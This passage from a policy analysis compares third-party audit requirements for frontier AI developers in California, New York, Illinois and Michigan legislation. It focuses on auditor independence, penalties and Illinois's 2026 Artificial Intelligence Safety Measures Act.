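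The audit would have covered all of the developer's safety duties under the bill, while later bills mostly had the auditor check whether a company followed its own protocol. An auditor could therefore have found that a developer followed its protocol fully but still broke the law because the protocol was too weak. That would have addressed the complaint that audits only test whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself. But auditors would also have had to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which is much harder than checking whether a test took place.

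SB 1047 would also have required the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

Under one provision, an auditor could not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in the report. Another let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from an auditor who "intentionally or with reckless disregard" broke the audit provisions or the state's audit regulations. The maximum was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for any later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

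The penalty clause was poorly drafted. The only breaches it made punishable without mentioning the auditor's state of mind were those of "paragraph (6)", but that paragraph requires the developer to publish the report. The ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7), so the drafters probably renumbered the list without updating the reference. The clause also tied the $50,000 limit to first violations of section 22604, which regulates companies that rent out large computing clusters and has nothing to do with audits. A court would probably have applied the limit to auditors anyway, but a defence lawyer could have used these errors to contest a penalty.

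In the case of the unopened log, the auditor who simply trusted a manager would not have been fined, because the bill did not penalize negligence. The auditor who signed after an engineer's warning might not have knowingly misrepresented anything, but could have been fined for recklessly failing to produce the detailed assessment the bill required. The auditor who had read the email admitting that the test never happened would also have broken the ban on misrepresentation. The bill was more lenient than the law on company accounts, under which the PCAOB can fine an auditor for a single negligent breach.

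The developer in this example might have avoided a fine even though its auditor had to pay one. SB 1047 allowed civil penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's training cost, and 30 percent for repeat violations, but only where a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Skipping a test without hurting anyone would not obviously qualify. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

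The bill contained little on auditor independence. It called for an "independent audit" by a third party and left the details to regulations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had until January 1, 2027 to issue them, a year after the first audits would have been due. The bill barred members of a new Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the regulations, from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated, but it contained no such ban for auditors.

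An earlier version of the bill gave the state more control over who could audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis, describes amendments under which a state office would have accredited auditors. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee said this was not "a state-sponsored licensing regime", though the requirement comes fairly close to one. By August, the bill no longer included the accreditation or the certificate, and the start date had moved from 2028 to 2026.

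Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His stated objections concerned the bill's scope rather than its audits. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

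### How SB 53 gained an audit clause and lost it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the regulation of frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more outside assessment. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report but at first required no audits. On July 16, 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee added an audit requirement with Wiener's agreement. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote, despite objections from the technology industry.

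The committee's July analysis of SB 53 justifies the change with an analogy to a teacher, who would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. It also quotes the experts' report at length, but only one of the experts' arguments bears directly on audits. They praised third-party evaluation partly because thousands of people of varied backgrounds are willing to look for flaws in AI models. That is a good reason to let many researchers test a model, but it gives little support for having one firm, under contract to the developer, check compliance with a protocol. The argument that does apply to audits is that outsiders are free of commercial ties, which may not be true of a paid auditor.

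The clause would have taken effect on January 1, 2030. It would have required each large developer to hire an "independent third-party auditor" every year to report whether the company had substantially complied with its protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. The auditor would have had access to everything the developer produced under the act and anything else reasonably necessary. The text did not define "independent", but it would have required the audit team to include at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the safety of foundation models, whether as employees or contractors.

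Far fewer people would have seen the results than under SB 1047. The developer had to keep the report for five years but did not have to publish it. The auditor had to send the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days of finishing, and this summary was exempt from public records requests. The public would have learned of the findings only through an annual state report that combined and anonymised them.

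The summary had to "fairly present, in all material respects, the outcome of the audit", wording close to that of accountants' opinions on company accounts. The auditor was not allowed to "knowingly include a material misrepresentation or omit a material fact" in the summary or the full report. Any violation by an auditor carried a penalty of up to $10,000, with no separate requirement of intent or recklessness.

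The SB 53 clause would have let more auditors escape liability than SB 1047, although it looks stricter. It required the summary to present fairly the outcome of the audit, not the state of the company, so an auditor who never opened the test log and found no violations could truthfully report having found none. SB 1047 would have required auditors to follow state regulations and produce a detailed assessment, whereas the SB 53 clause set no standard for the audit work. A careless or even reckless audit might therefore have broken no rule.

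An auditor who lied would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000, the same maximum as for a developer that unknowingly published a document late. The developer could also have avoided the penalty for a first violation of that kind by correcting it within 30 days. For a developer's knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, the maximum would have been $1 million for a first violation and $10 million for later ones.

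Amendments of September 5, 2025 removed the audit clause about seven weeks after it was added. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill a week later by 59 votes to 7. The Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8.

The committee's September analysis lists the audits first among many cuts made "to address opposition concerns". The opponents included the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Business Software Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless it changed. It is unclear which of these groups, if any, asked for the audits to be cut. The committee quotes a joint letter in which the last three thank Wiener for recent improvements and complain about penalties, trade secrets and the focus on large companies. The quoted text does not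 mention audits.

Press accounts are consistent with this but do not settle the question. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill as a whole to technology industry lobbying. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that Wiener, asked in November about the last-minute changes, could not recall key details. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published just after the amendments, said that removing the audits made OpenAI's warnings about stifled innovation look even weaker. Anthropic supported the slimmed-down bill and praised its reliance on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates".

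The same round of amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The July draft would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. The committee noted in September that the final bill leaves auditors unprotected. The gap also affects outsiders whom developers invite in voluntarily.

### The clause New York dropped before its legislature voted

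As introduced, New York's RAISE Act had an audit clause much like that of SB 1047. It required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify compliance, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *AI Audits*, a policy memo from around September 2025, reports that version A of the bill called for an annual audit, a review of internal controls, and a certification signed by the lead auditor. Version B dropped these requirements and relied on a published protocol, an annual review by the developer itself, and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

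Both houses passed version B in June 2025, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) confirms that Governor Hochul signed that version in December. The audit requirement had therefore been removed months before Hochul negotiated her changes, though she made it less likely to return. City & State New York (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, which had by then lost its own audit clause, and that the final deal used SB 53 as its base.

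It is less clear in New York than in California who asked legislators to drop the audits, and why. The State Senate said in its announcement that large technology companies spent millions of dollars on lobbying, but that is evidence of pressure on the whole bill rather than on the audit clause.

California's committee seems to have relied on an outdated version of New York's RAISE Act when it added audits to SB 53 in July. The committee called the presence of audits in the RAISE Act "arguably the most significant difference" between the bills and cited New York's example as a reason to add them. Its footnote linked to version A, but New York's legislature had already passed version B, which no longer required audits.

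Critics think the enacted law leaves too much to developers. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can comply by using either rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants". The wording does allow both, but an audit clause would not necessarily have changed that unless it also specified who was fit to be an auditor, and most of these bills included very little about that.

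### Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668

Two bills from 2025 kept the audit duty and would have required an audit every year, starting in 2026. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506) would have applied to any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. Michigan's HB 4668, introduced on June 24, 2025, was very similar, according to *AI Audits*.

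In both states, the auditor would have reported whether the developer had followed its protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to judge. The auditor would also have had to flag possible breaches of the rules against false statements and improper redactions. This second duty went further than the SB 53 clause because it required checking what the company told the public as well as what it did. A developer that followed its protocol could still have received a bad report if its published risk assessment left out an alarming test result.

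The access clauses were almost the same as those in SB 53. Both bills required the developer to publish the full report within 90 days, with justified redactions, and the Attorney General could see the unredacted version.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 (July 2025 draft) | Illinois HB 3506 | Michigan HB 4668 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2030 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Main yardstick | All the developer's safety duties | The developer's protocol | The protocol, plus honesty and redaction rules | The protocol, plus honesty and redaction rules |
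| Who may audit | A third party; details left to regulations | An "independent" third party with compliance and technical experts | A "reputable" third party | A third party with compliance and technical experts |
| Who sees the report | The public, with redactions | The state, in summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Maximum penalty for auditors | $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million for related violations | $10,000 | None | None known |

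Both bills did little to ensure that auditors were independent. HB 3506 asked only for a "reputable third-party auditor", which would not have excluded a well-known firm that owned shares in the developer or had just helped write its protocol. The drafters had considered the problem, because elsewhere the bill requires developers to describe the role of any "financially disinterested third parties" in their safety work, but they did not apply that standard to the auditor. Michigan's requirement of compliance and technical expertise would have excluded some unqualified firms, but not qualified firms with conflicts of interest.

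In both states, the penalties of up to $1 million were aimed at developers. Under Illinois's HB 3506, a developer that refused to hire an auditor or withheld documents from one could have been fined, but the Attorney General could not have fined an auditor for lying. The state could have sought a court order under the bill or used general fraud laws, but an auditor that left a log unopened would probably have faced only embarrassment.

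Neither bill had become law by July 2026, when Illinois enacted a separate bill, SB 315. Unpassed bills lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends, at the end of 2026 in Michigan and in January 2027 in Illinois.

### Are there too few auditors?

The most serious objection to all these clauses was that hardly anyone was qualified to do the audits. Californians commenting on the experts' draft report in March 2025 called outside evaluation an immature field. They said it lacked standards and a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The same concern came up over several other California bills, including AB 1405.

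These complaints call for different remedies. A legislature can solve the access problem directly by requiring developers to give auditors access to their files, as all four bills in the table did. It can encourage audit firms to hire and train people by guaranteeing them customers. It cannot create a science of measurement by law, but it can fund research or appoint someone to write standards.

The California committee made the best case for a mandate in its July analysis, where it argued that governments should help create useful markets when "economic forces do not support that market". Firms have little reason to train AI auditors while developers can do without them, so the shortage is partly due to the lack of a mandate. Waiting for the profession to mature first could mean waiting indefinitely. The committee's answer was to announce the duty in 2025 and start it in 2030, giving firms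 more than four years to prepare.

Two further points support the committee. First, there would be few audits. SB 53 in its July form covered only developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in revenue, probably no more than a dozen or so companies. A state would need a handful of competent teams, not a profession the size of accountancy. Second, no single firm needs every skill. *AI Audits* suggests that a large accounting firm could lead the audit and sign the report, with an evaluation group as technical subcontractor and a security firm where necessary. The expertise clauses in SB 53 and the Michigan bill would have allowed this by letting auditors contract for the experts they lacked.

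But the few groups that understand frontier models best are often the ones that developers have already hired to help test them. The rule against self-review that the memo favours would therefore shrink an already small pool of auditors. An auditor would also find it hard to replace a lost client, because there are only a dozen potential clients.

Opponents of a mandate can argue that it creates demand for signed reports rather than good ones. A developer that must have an audit by December will buy one from whoever is available, and has no obvious reason to prefer the most thorough auditor. Such an audit could be worse than none, because a clean report may lead the public to trust the company more. *AI Audits* itself lists false assurance among the dangers, citing a 2025 paper by Aidan Homewood and colleagues on outside reviews of AI safety frameworks.

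The memo supports audits and cites failures in other industries to show what happens without independent checks, but some of its examples better support the opposing case. Before the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, European rules already relied on laboratory tests of new cars, but the manufacturers paid the testing services and almost nobody checked emissions on the road. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had an outside auditor when it collapsed in 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused that auditor of misconduct, and the memo cites a *Financial Times* report that the auditor had not understood the crypto market. Critics fear a similar failure in AI, in which a firm with the right credentials approves a new kind of business that it does not understand.

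The memo's best counterexample is the North American electricity grid. Until the blackout of August 2003, utilities followed reliability standards voluntarily. An official inquiry concluded that compliance had to be mandatory, and Congress then gave the standards legal force, backed by audits and penalties. This suggests that compulsory checks can work, but the industry already had written standards and engineers who knew them, so Congress did not have to create a profession. The accounting profession was likewise already large and well organised in 2002, when Sarbanes-Oxley gave auditors the new task of vouching for companies' internal controls.

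These cases don show how good the first audits were after a mandate began, or how quickly they improved. They also come mostly from scandals, which attract more attention than ordinary competent audits. So the evidence is too thin to say whether mandates usually produce a competent profession. The grid and accounting had written standards before the law made checks compulsory, and AI auditing still lacks them. In car testing and at FTX, an outside check existed but was too narrow or too poorly informed to catch the problem.

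The shortage was therefore a strong objection to starting in 2026, as SB 1047, HB 3506 and HB 4668 proposed. SB 1047 would even have required the first audits a year before its binding rules for auditors were due. The shortage was a much weaker objection to SB 53, which allowed more than four years to prepare. Critics could fairly have asked for a later date, a pilot or a system of accreditation, but removing the clause took away the one deadline that might have persuaded firms to prepare. However, the clause gave nobody the job of writing audit standards before 2030. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 came closest to meeting the objection, because it would have given a state office until 2028 to decide which auditors were competent and would not have required developers to have an auditor before then.

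## Illinois: a yearly independent audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and the duty to hire an auditor begins on January 1, 2028. This gives developers and would-be auditors about eighteen months to prepare. The audit clause that California cut from SB 53 would have given them more than four years. Illinois also did not create an accreditation office like the one California's legislators considered in 2024, so the quality of its audits will depend largely on section 10(d) of the Act, which is about 500 words long.

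### Ten days in May

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, proposed audits in February 2026 in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), a broader bill that also covered chatbots and child protection. On May 11 she put a narrower text into SB 315, a placeholder bill left over from 2025. The first audit clause in SB 315, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), required a yearly "independent audit" consistent with "best practices" but set no qualifications for the auditor. In committee on May 13, John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said he saw nothing "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

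Edly-Allen filed a much longer clause on May 19. Schweikert reports that the week's amendments followed requests from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, and Anthropic, which will have to hire an auditor.

| | May 11 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Standard of work | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
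| Auditor's competence | No rule | "Demonstrated competence", including experience with frontier safety experts |
| Financial interests and contingent fees | No rule | Both banned |
| Breaches the auditor must report | Any that it identifies | Material ones |
| Redactions in the state's copy, on request | Only those that federal law requires | The same kinds as in the public copy |
| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days after the developer receives it |

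The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same audit and penalty clauses as the engrossed text that the Senate passed on May 21, because the House did not change them.

Under the May 19 amendment, Curran's neighbour would no longer qualify as an auditor. But the amendment also made the audits less revealing, because auditors may now disregard minor breaches and the state is no longer entitled to a nearly complete copy of the report.

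### What the auditor has to check

The audit checks compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10 of the Act, which covers the developer's framework and its yearly review, the reports that accompany new models, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, the ban on misleading statements and the limits on redaction. So if a developer followed its framework but published a misleading account of a test, the auditor should report a breach. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit more narrowly, as a check against the developer's own framework.

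The auditor has no duty to check incident reports to the state, ownership disclosures or whistleblower protections, which are in other sections of the Act. A developer could fail to tell the state about a serious incident and still receive a clean audit, unless its framework had promised such reports. Some law firms describe the audit more broadly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, refers to an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general.

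The Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to assess for themselves whether a developer's safeguards work, although the law firm Cooley expects AI audits to verify this. The Act supports Cooley's expectation only indirectly. A framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, so the auditor has to find out whether those reviews took place, and a conscientious auditor would notice if they were worthless.

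The meaning of "generally accepted auditing standards" is unclear here. American accountants use the phrase for the professional rules on auditing financial statements, which cover planning, evidence and the auditor's independence. The legislature may have meant those rules, which don't cover AI safety tests, or equivalent rules for AI, for which there are only candidates so far. The Act doesn't assign any official to decide what the phrase means. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act, could issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

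The auditor must have experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the audit team need not include such a person. The SB 53 clause would have required an expert on the team. A large accounting firm that once hired an expert as a consultant could claim the required experience, while a new firm founded by leading safety researchers might lack it because the firm has never employed anyone. The developer decides whether an auditor is competent, and the Attorney General can dispute the choice only afterwards.

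### Access on the developer's terms

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. In the case of the unopened log, the developer could not lawfully refuse an auditor who asked to see it. But it could require the auditor to read the log at the company's offices, take no notes and leave without copies. The Act permits such restrictions to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Restrictions that prevented the auditor from doing the work would presumably breach the right of access, but the Act doesn't say when restrictions become too tight.

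Some secrecy is sensible because a leak of model weights, or of test results showing how a model could help make a pathogen, might do serious harm. A small evaluation group is also probably easier to hack than a large developer. But secrecy may leave the auditor without a record of its work. PCAOB inspectors judge an audit of company accounts by reading the auditor's working papers, and gaps in Grant Thornton's file helped the investors in the Winstar case. An Illinois auditor working under a no-notes rule could truthfully tell an investigator that it has no records to show. Even without such a rule, the Act does not require auditors to keep working papers.

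The developer may also impose confidentiality requirements, and the Act makes no exception for an auditor who discovers an imminent danger. Its whistleblower section stops developers from silencing employees who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, but that probably doesn't include an outside auditor's staff. The Act separately amends the state's Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against employees who report a violation in good faith. A junior auditor who reported her own firm for signing without opening the log would have a good claim to this protection, because the Act requires auditors to follow auditing standards. If the firm itself went to the authorities, the Act would not protect it from a lawsuit by the developer for breach of confidence.

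### The report and its redactions

The auditor's report must contain seven things:

1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the appointment and authority of the senior staff responsible;
4. a list of the people involved in the audit;
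5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that those people have;
6. the methodology, and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit".

The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". Skipping a test for biological weapons risk would surely be material, but running a test two weeks late might not be. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "internal controls" either.

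The account of the information reviewed is the most useful of these requirements in the case of the unopened log. An auditor who never opened the log must either leave it out of the account, which a careful reader may notice, or lie. The signature identifies the person responsible for the lie, although the signer doesn't need a licence and doesn't sign under oath.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

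DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The Agency and the Attorney General can ask to see it, but only with the redactions the Act allows in the public version, so they gain little by asking. Two other clauses suggest that the state would have more access. One exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public records requests. The other requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The Attorney General could presumably sue and ask the court to order the developer to produce the full report, but would have to decide whether to sue without having seen it.

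### Four conflicts of interest

A developer may not hire an auditor if either one "has a financial interest in the other party". It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. Both rules bind the developer rather than the auditor. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. The term clearly covers an evaluation company's stock in the developer and a developer's stake in the evaluation company, but other ties are harder to classify.

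The Act does not clearly say whether an accounting firm may audit a listed developer when one of the firm's partners owns shares in it. The ban applies to interests held by "the third party", which is the firm rather than the partner. The duty to report staff conflicts also suggests that legislators expected some people with conflicts to work on audits. However, the Act calls for an "independent" audit, and the accountants' rules, if they apply, would keep a shareholder off the audit team. A court would probably object if the partner had led the audit, but might not if she had no part in it. Shares in the developer's parent company are harder to classify. Affiliates' revenue counts towards whether a developer is large under the Act, but the conflict rule mentions only the developer. The wording therefore leaves room to argue that shares in the parent are allowed, but this would be a weak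 defence because an investor in the parent profits when the subsidiary does well.

**Consulting.** The Act probably allows an auditor to sell advice to the developer it audits. Consulting fees are not a stake in the company, and the Act lets a developer pay an auditor "for its services" without limiting those services to the audit. A firm could help write a developer's framework and certify compliance with it later the same year, the kind of arrangement Congress restricted after Enron. The Attorney General could argue that such a firm isn't independent, but would have no list of forbidden services to cite. The ban on contingent fees covers "any payment", so a developer may not promise a consulting contract in return for a clean report, though the auditor may still guess that a clean report will lead to one.

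An auditor who hopes to work for the developer breaks no rule, since the Act has no waiting period like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. If the lead auditor is negotiating a job there, the report should list this among the staff's conflicts, and readers can discount the findings. If she only hopes for an offer, the firm may not know about the conflict. Evaluators and developers want many of the same specialists, so this could be the most common of the four conflicts.

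**Shared investors.** Suppose a venture capital fund owns a tenth of the developer and most of the auditor. The ban doesn't apply because neither company has a stake in the other, even though the auditor's owner stands to lose money from a damaging report. The same is true of a nonprofit evaluator whose main donor holds shares in the developer. A privately held developer must file a yearly statement naming everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it (for publicly traded companies the threshold is 50 percent). Auditors don't have to file one, so the state will have only half of the information it needs to spot such links.

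### Fines for the developer, none for the auditor

Section 25 of the Act penalises a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to have the audit, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. If each missed audit counts as one violation, a developer with no earlier violations would risk at most $7 million for missing three yearly audits.

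The Act sets no penalty for auditors, does not distinguish careless auditors from lying ones, and creates no register from which the state could remove them. In the case of the unopened log, the Attorney General could seek a fine from the developer for skipping the test. None of the three auditors would owe anything under the Act, not even the one who had read the email admitting that the test never happened, whereas California's SB 1047 would have allowed fines against two of them.

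The Attorney General may be able to penalize a developer for hiring an auditor with a conflict of interest. Section 25 fines a developer that has not had the independent audit "as required by" subsection (d). Subsection (d) forbids a developer to hire an auditor that owns shares in it, so a developer that does so has arguably not had the audit the Act requires. The developer would answer that it did have an audit, that "as required by" only identifies which audit the legislature meant, and that courts should read penalty clauses narrowly. The Attorney General has the better argument, because section 25 sets no separate fine for hiring a conflicted auditor and the ban would otherwise have little effect. If the ban doesn't clearly cover the conflict, as with consulting, the Attorney General's case would depend entirely on the word "independent".

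If a developer and its auditor agreed beforehand to a sham audit in which nobody would open any files, then no audit took place, and a court should have little trouble fining the developer. If the developer paid in good faith for a real audit and the auditor did no work, the developer might still have to pay the fine, because Section 25 doesn't make the fine for a missing audit depend on what the developer knew. A court could reduce the amount, but the auditor would not be fined. If the auditor did some work but did it badly, the state would probably need to show something close to the securities-law idea of an audit that "amounted to no audit at all".

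Two other grounds may be easier to prove. First, a report without one of the seven required items is arguably not a "compliant document", and failing to publish a compliant document is itself a violation. Second, a developer that knows it skipped a test and then posts a summary saying it passed its audit has made a misleading statement about its compliance. A clean report can help the developer defend against this second claim, because the Act excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A compliance chief who didn't know about the skipped test could point to the auditor's signature.

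Other laws might apply to a dishonest auditor, since section 30 preserves existing duties and remedies. A deceived developer could sue for breach of contract and try to recover its fine, but a complicit one would not want to. Someone who lost money by relying on a report the auditor knew was false could sue for fraud. A person injured by the model would find that harder because they probably never read the report. Investors in a listed developer might bring a securities claim, for which recklessness can be enough. Regulators could also discipline a licensed accounting firm, but evaluation groups usually have no licence.

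Consumer protection law is the least certain route. The Act bars private lawsuits over violations of its terms. The law firm Akerman considers it an open question whether private litigants could use such violations to support other claims, such as those under consumer protection statutes. An auditor would also argue that it sold nothing to consumers, because its customer was the developer. These laws are mostly useful against an auditor who lied, and one who carelessly trusted a manager would face little legal risk except from the client.

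### One audit, from engagement to fine

Suppose a developer had $2 billion in revenue in 2027 and has promised in its framework to test every new model for biological weapons risk. Its first year might go as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | The framework and audit duties begin. |
| February 14 | The developer hires an auditor for a fixed fee, after both confirm that neither has a stake in the other. |
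| June 5 | The developer releases a new model without running the promised test. |
| July to September | The auditor reads files at the developer's offices, opens the test log and finds the gap. |
| October 2 | The auditor delivers a signed report that lists the missing test as a material deviation. |
| November 1 | Last day for the developer to post the summary and redacted report, and to send the report to the Agency and the Attorney General. |
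| Early 2029 | The Attorney General sues the developer for breaking its framework and asks for up to $1 million. |

The fine could be higher if the developer's report on the June model had claimed the test took place. The developer would then have made a misleading statement as well as broken a promise, and the Attorney General might argue that the statement was a subsequent violation, with a limit of $3 million. The Act doesn't specify whether "subsequent" means later in time or after an earlier penalty.

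Several of these dates are guesses, because the Act sets few deadlines. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from January 1, 2028, which could mean having one under contract that day or at any point in the year. The auditor has no deadline for finishing the report. The 30 days begin only when the developer receives it, so a company unhappy with a draft has a reason to keep asking for revisions. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty begins 90 days later, on April 1.

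Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and serve as evidence in lawsuits. Reports should be used this way in this example, but the risk also gives developers a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028, so that the developer could find and fix a gap in its testing without having to publish the result.

If the auditor had not opened the log, the developer would have posted a clean report on November 1, and the Attorney General would have received the same report. From January 2029, the Agency must send legislators a yearly report, but it is mainly required to cover safety incidents and suggested changes to the law, not audit findings. The missing test would probably stay hidden unless an employee reported it.

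### TechNet's objection and the replies

The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Curran became a co-sponsor on the day of the House vote. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI suddenly changed its position and now wants matching state laws to form a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

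The audit clause was the main point of dispute. After the May 19 amendment, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that Illinois would still ask private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. In a letter to Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) complained, as Californians had, of a shortage of auditors and standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned of "process for process's sake" and preferred the approach of Virginia and Connecticut, which told state officials to study independent verification before requiring it.

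The trade association NetChoice put the case most forcefully. In its testimony to a House committee, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argued that developers would have to choose between hiring "non-existent auditors" and risking fines of up to $3 million. She asked legislators to remove the clause or at least commission a study first. Part of her testimony concerned a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a definition of child safety risk, neither of which is in SB 315. They may come from Edly-Allen's earlier bill, which covered child protection. In her June 2 letter asking Pritzker for a veto, she dropped these points and concentrated on the audits.

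Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told Capitol News Illinois that staff and legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the work. He said they had found a "developing robust ecosystem" of boutique firms, as well as large accounting firms with the necessary skills, and were comfortable keeping the clause. In reply to critics, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the start date leaves enough time, that a legal duty will encourage firms to develop methods, and that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task. It adds that this is possible only if the framework is concrete. An auditor cannot check some developers' current promises, such as one that they "may" seek outside advice.

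TechNet was partly right. Auditors don't need a national standard to establish whether a test took place, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a deviation is material or whether senior staff have enough authority. The Act doesn't require the Agency to write rules that could resolve such disagreements. It also has no exemption for a developer that searches in good faith but finds no qualified auditor. Didech's reply shows that some firms are willing to do the work, but the boutiques have little experience of compliance audits and the accounting firms have little experience of frontier models.

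The objection about cost is weaker, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, doesn't need an audit. Schweikert reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for young companies without lawyers. Kudon argues that companies could outgrow the revenue limit as the industry expands, but a company with that much revenue could presumably afford a lawyer.

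### If Congress passes its own audit law

When he signed the bill, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Section 17 of the Act requires the Agency to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the Act's conditions. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and it counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets those rules.

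To qualify, the federal rules must require incident reporting at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, though the reports need not go to Illinois, and must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. They must also require independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that the matching clauses in California and New York have no audit condition. The May 11 draft of SB 315 didn't have one either. A federal law that relied on disclosure alone might therefore replace the rules in California and New York but not those in Illinois, unless Congress expressly overrode state law.

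The condition is slightly stricter than Illinois's own rule because the federal audit must cover incident reporting. The Illinois audit does not, since incident reporting is in section 15 of the Act. A company that opts for the federal rules and then breaks them violates the Illinois Act. Akerman notes that the Illinois Attorney General could therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government had chosen not to enforce.

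Opponents could also challenge the Act in court. Akerman thinks they are likely to argue that the Act compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, that terms such as "meaningful human oversight" are too vague, and that the Act burdens commerce between states. The firm expects all three arguments to face difficulty because the required disclosures are mostly factual, courts tolerate general terms in civil regulation, and the Act doesn't favour Illinois companies over others. It also doubts that courts will seriously consider the Act before mid-2027, in which case developers would be choosing their first auditors while a case was still under way.

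## California's AB 1405: a register of AI auditors

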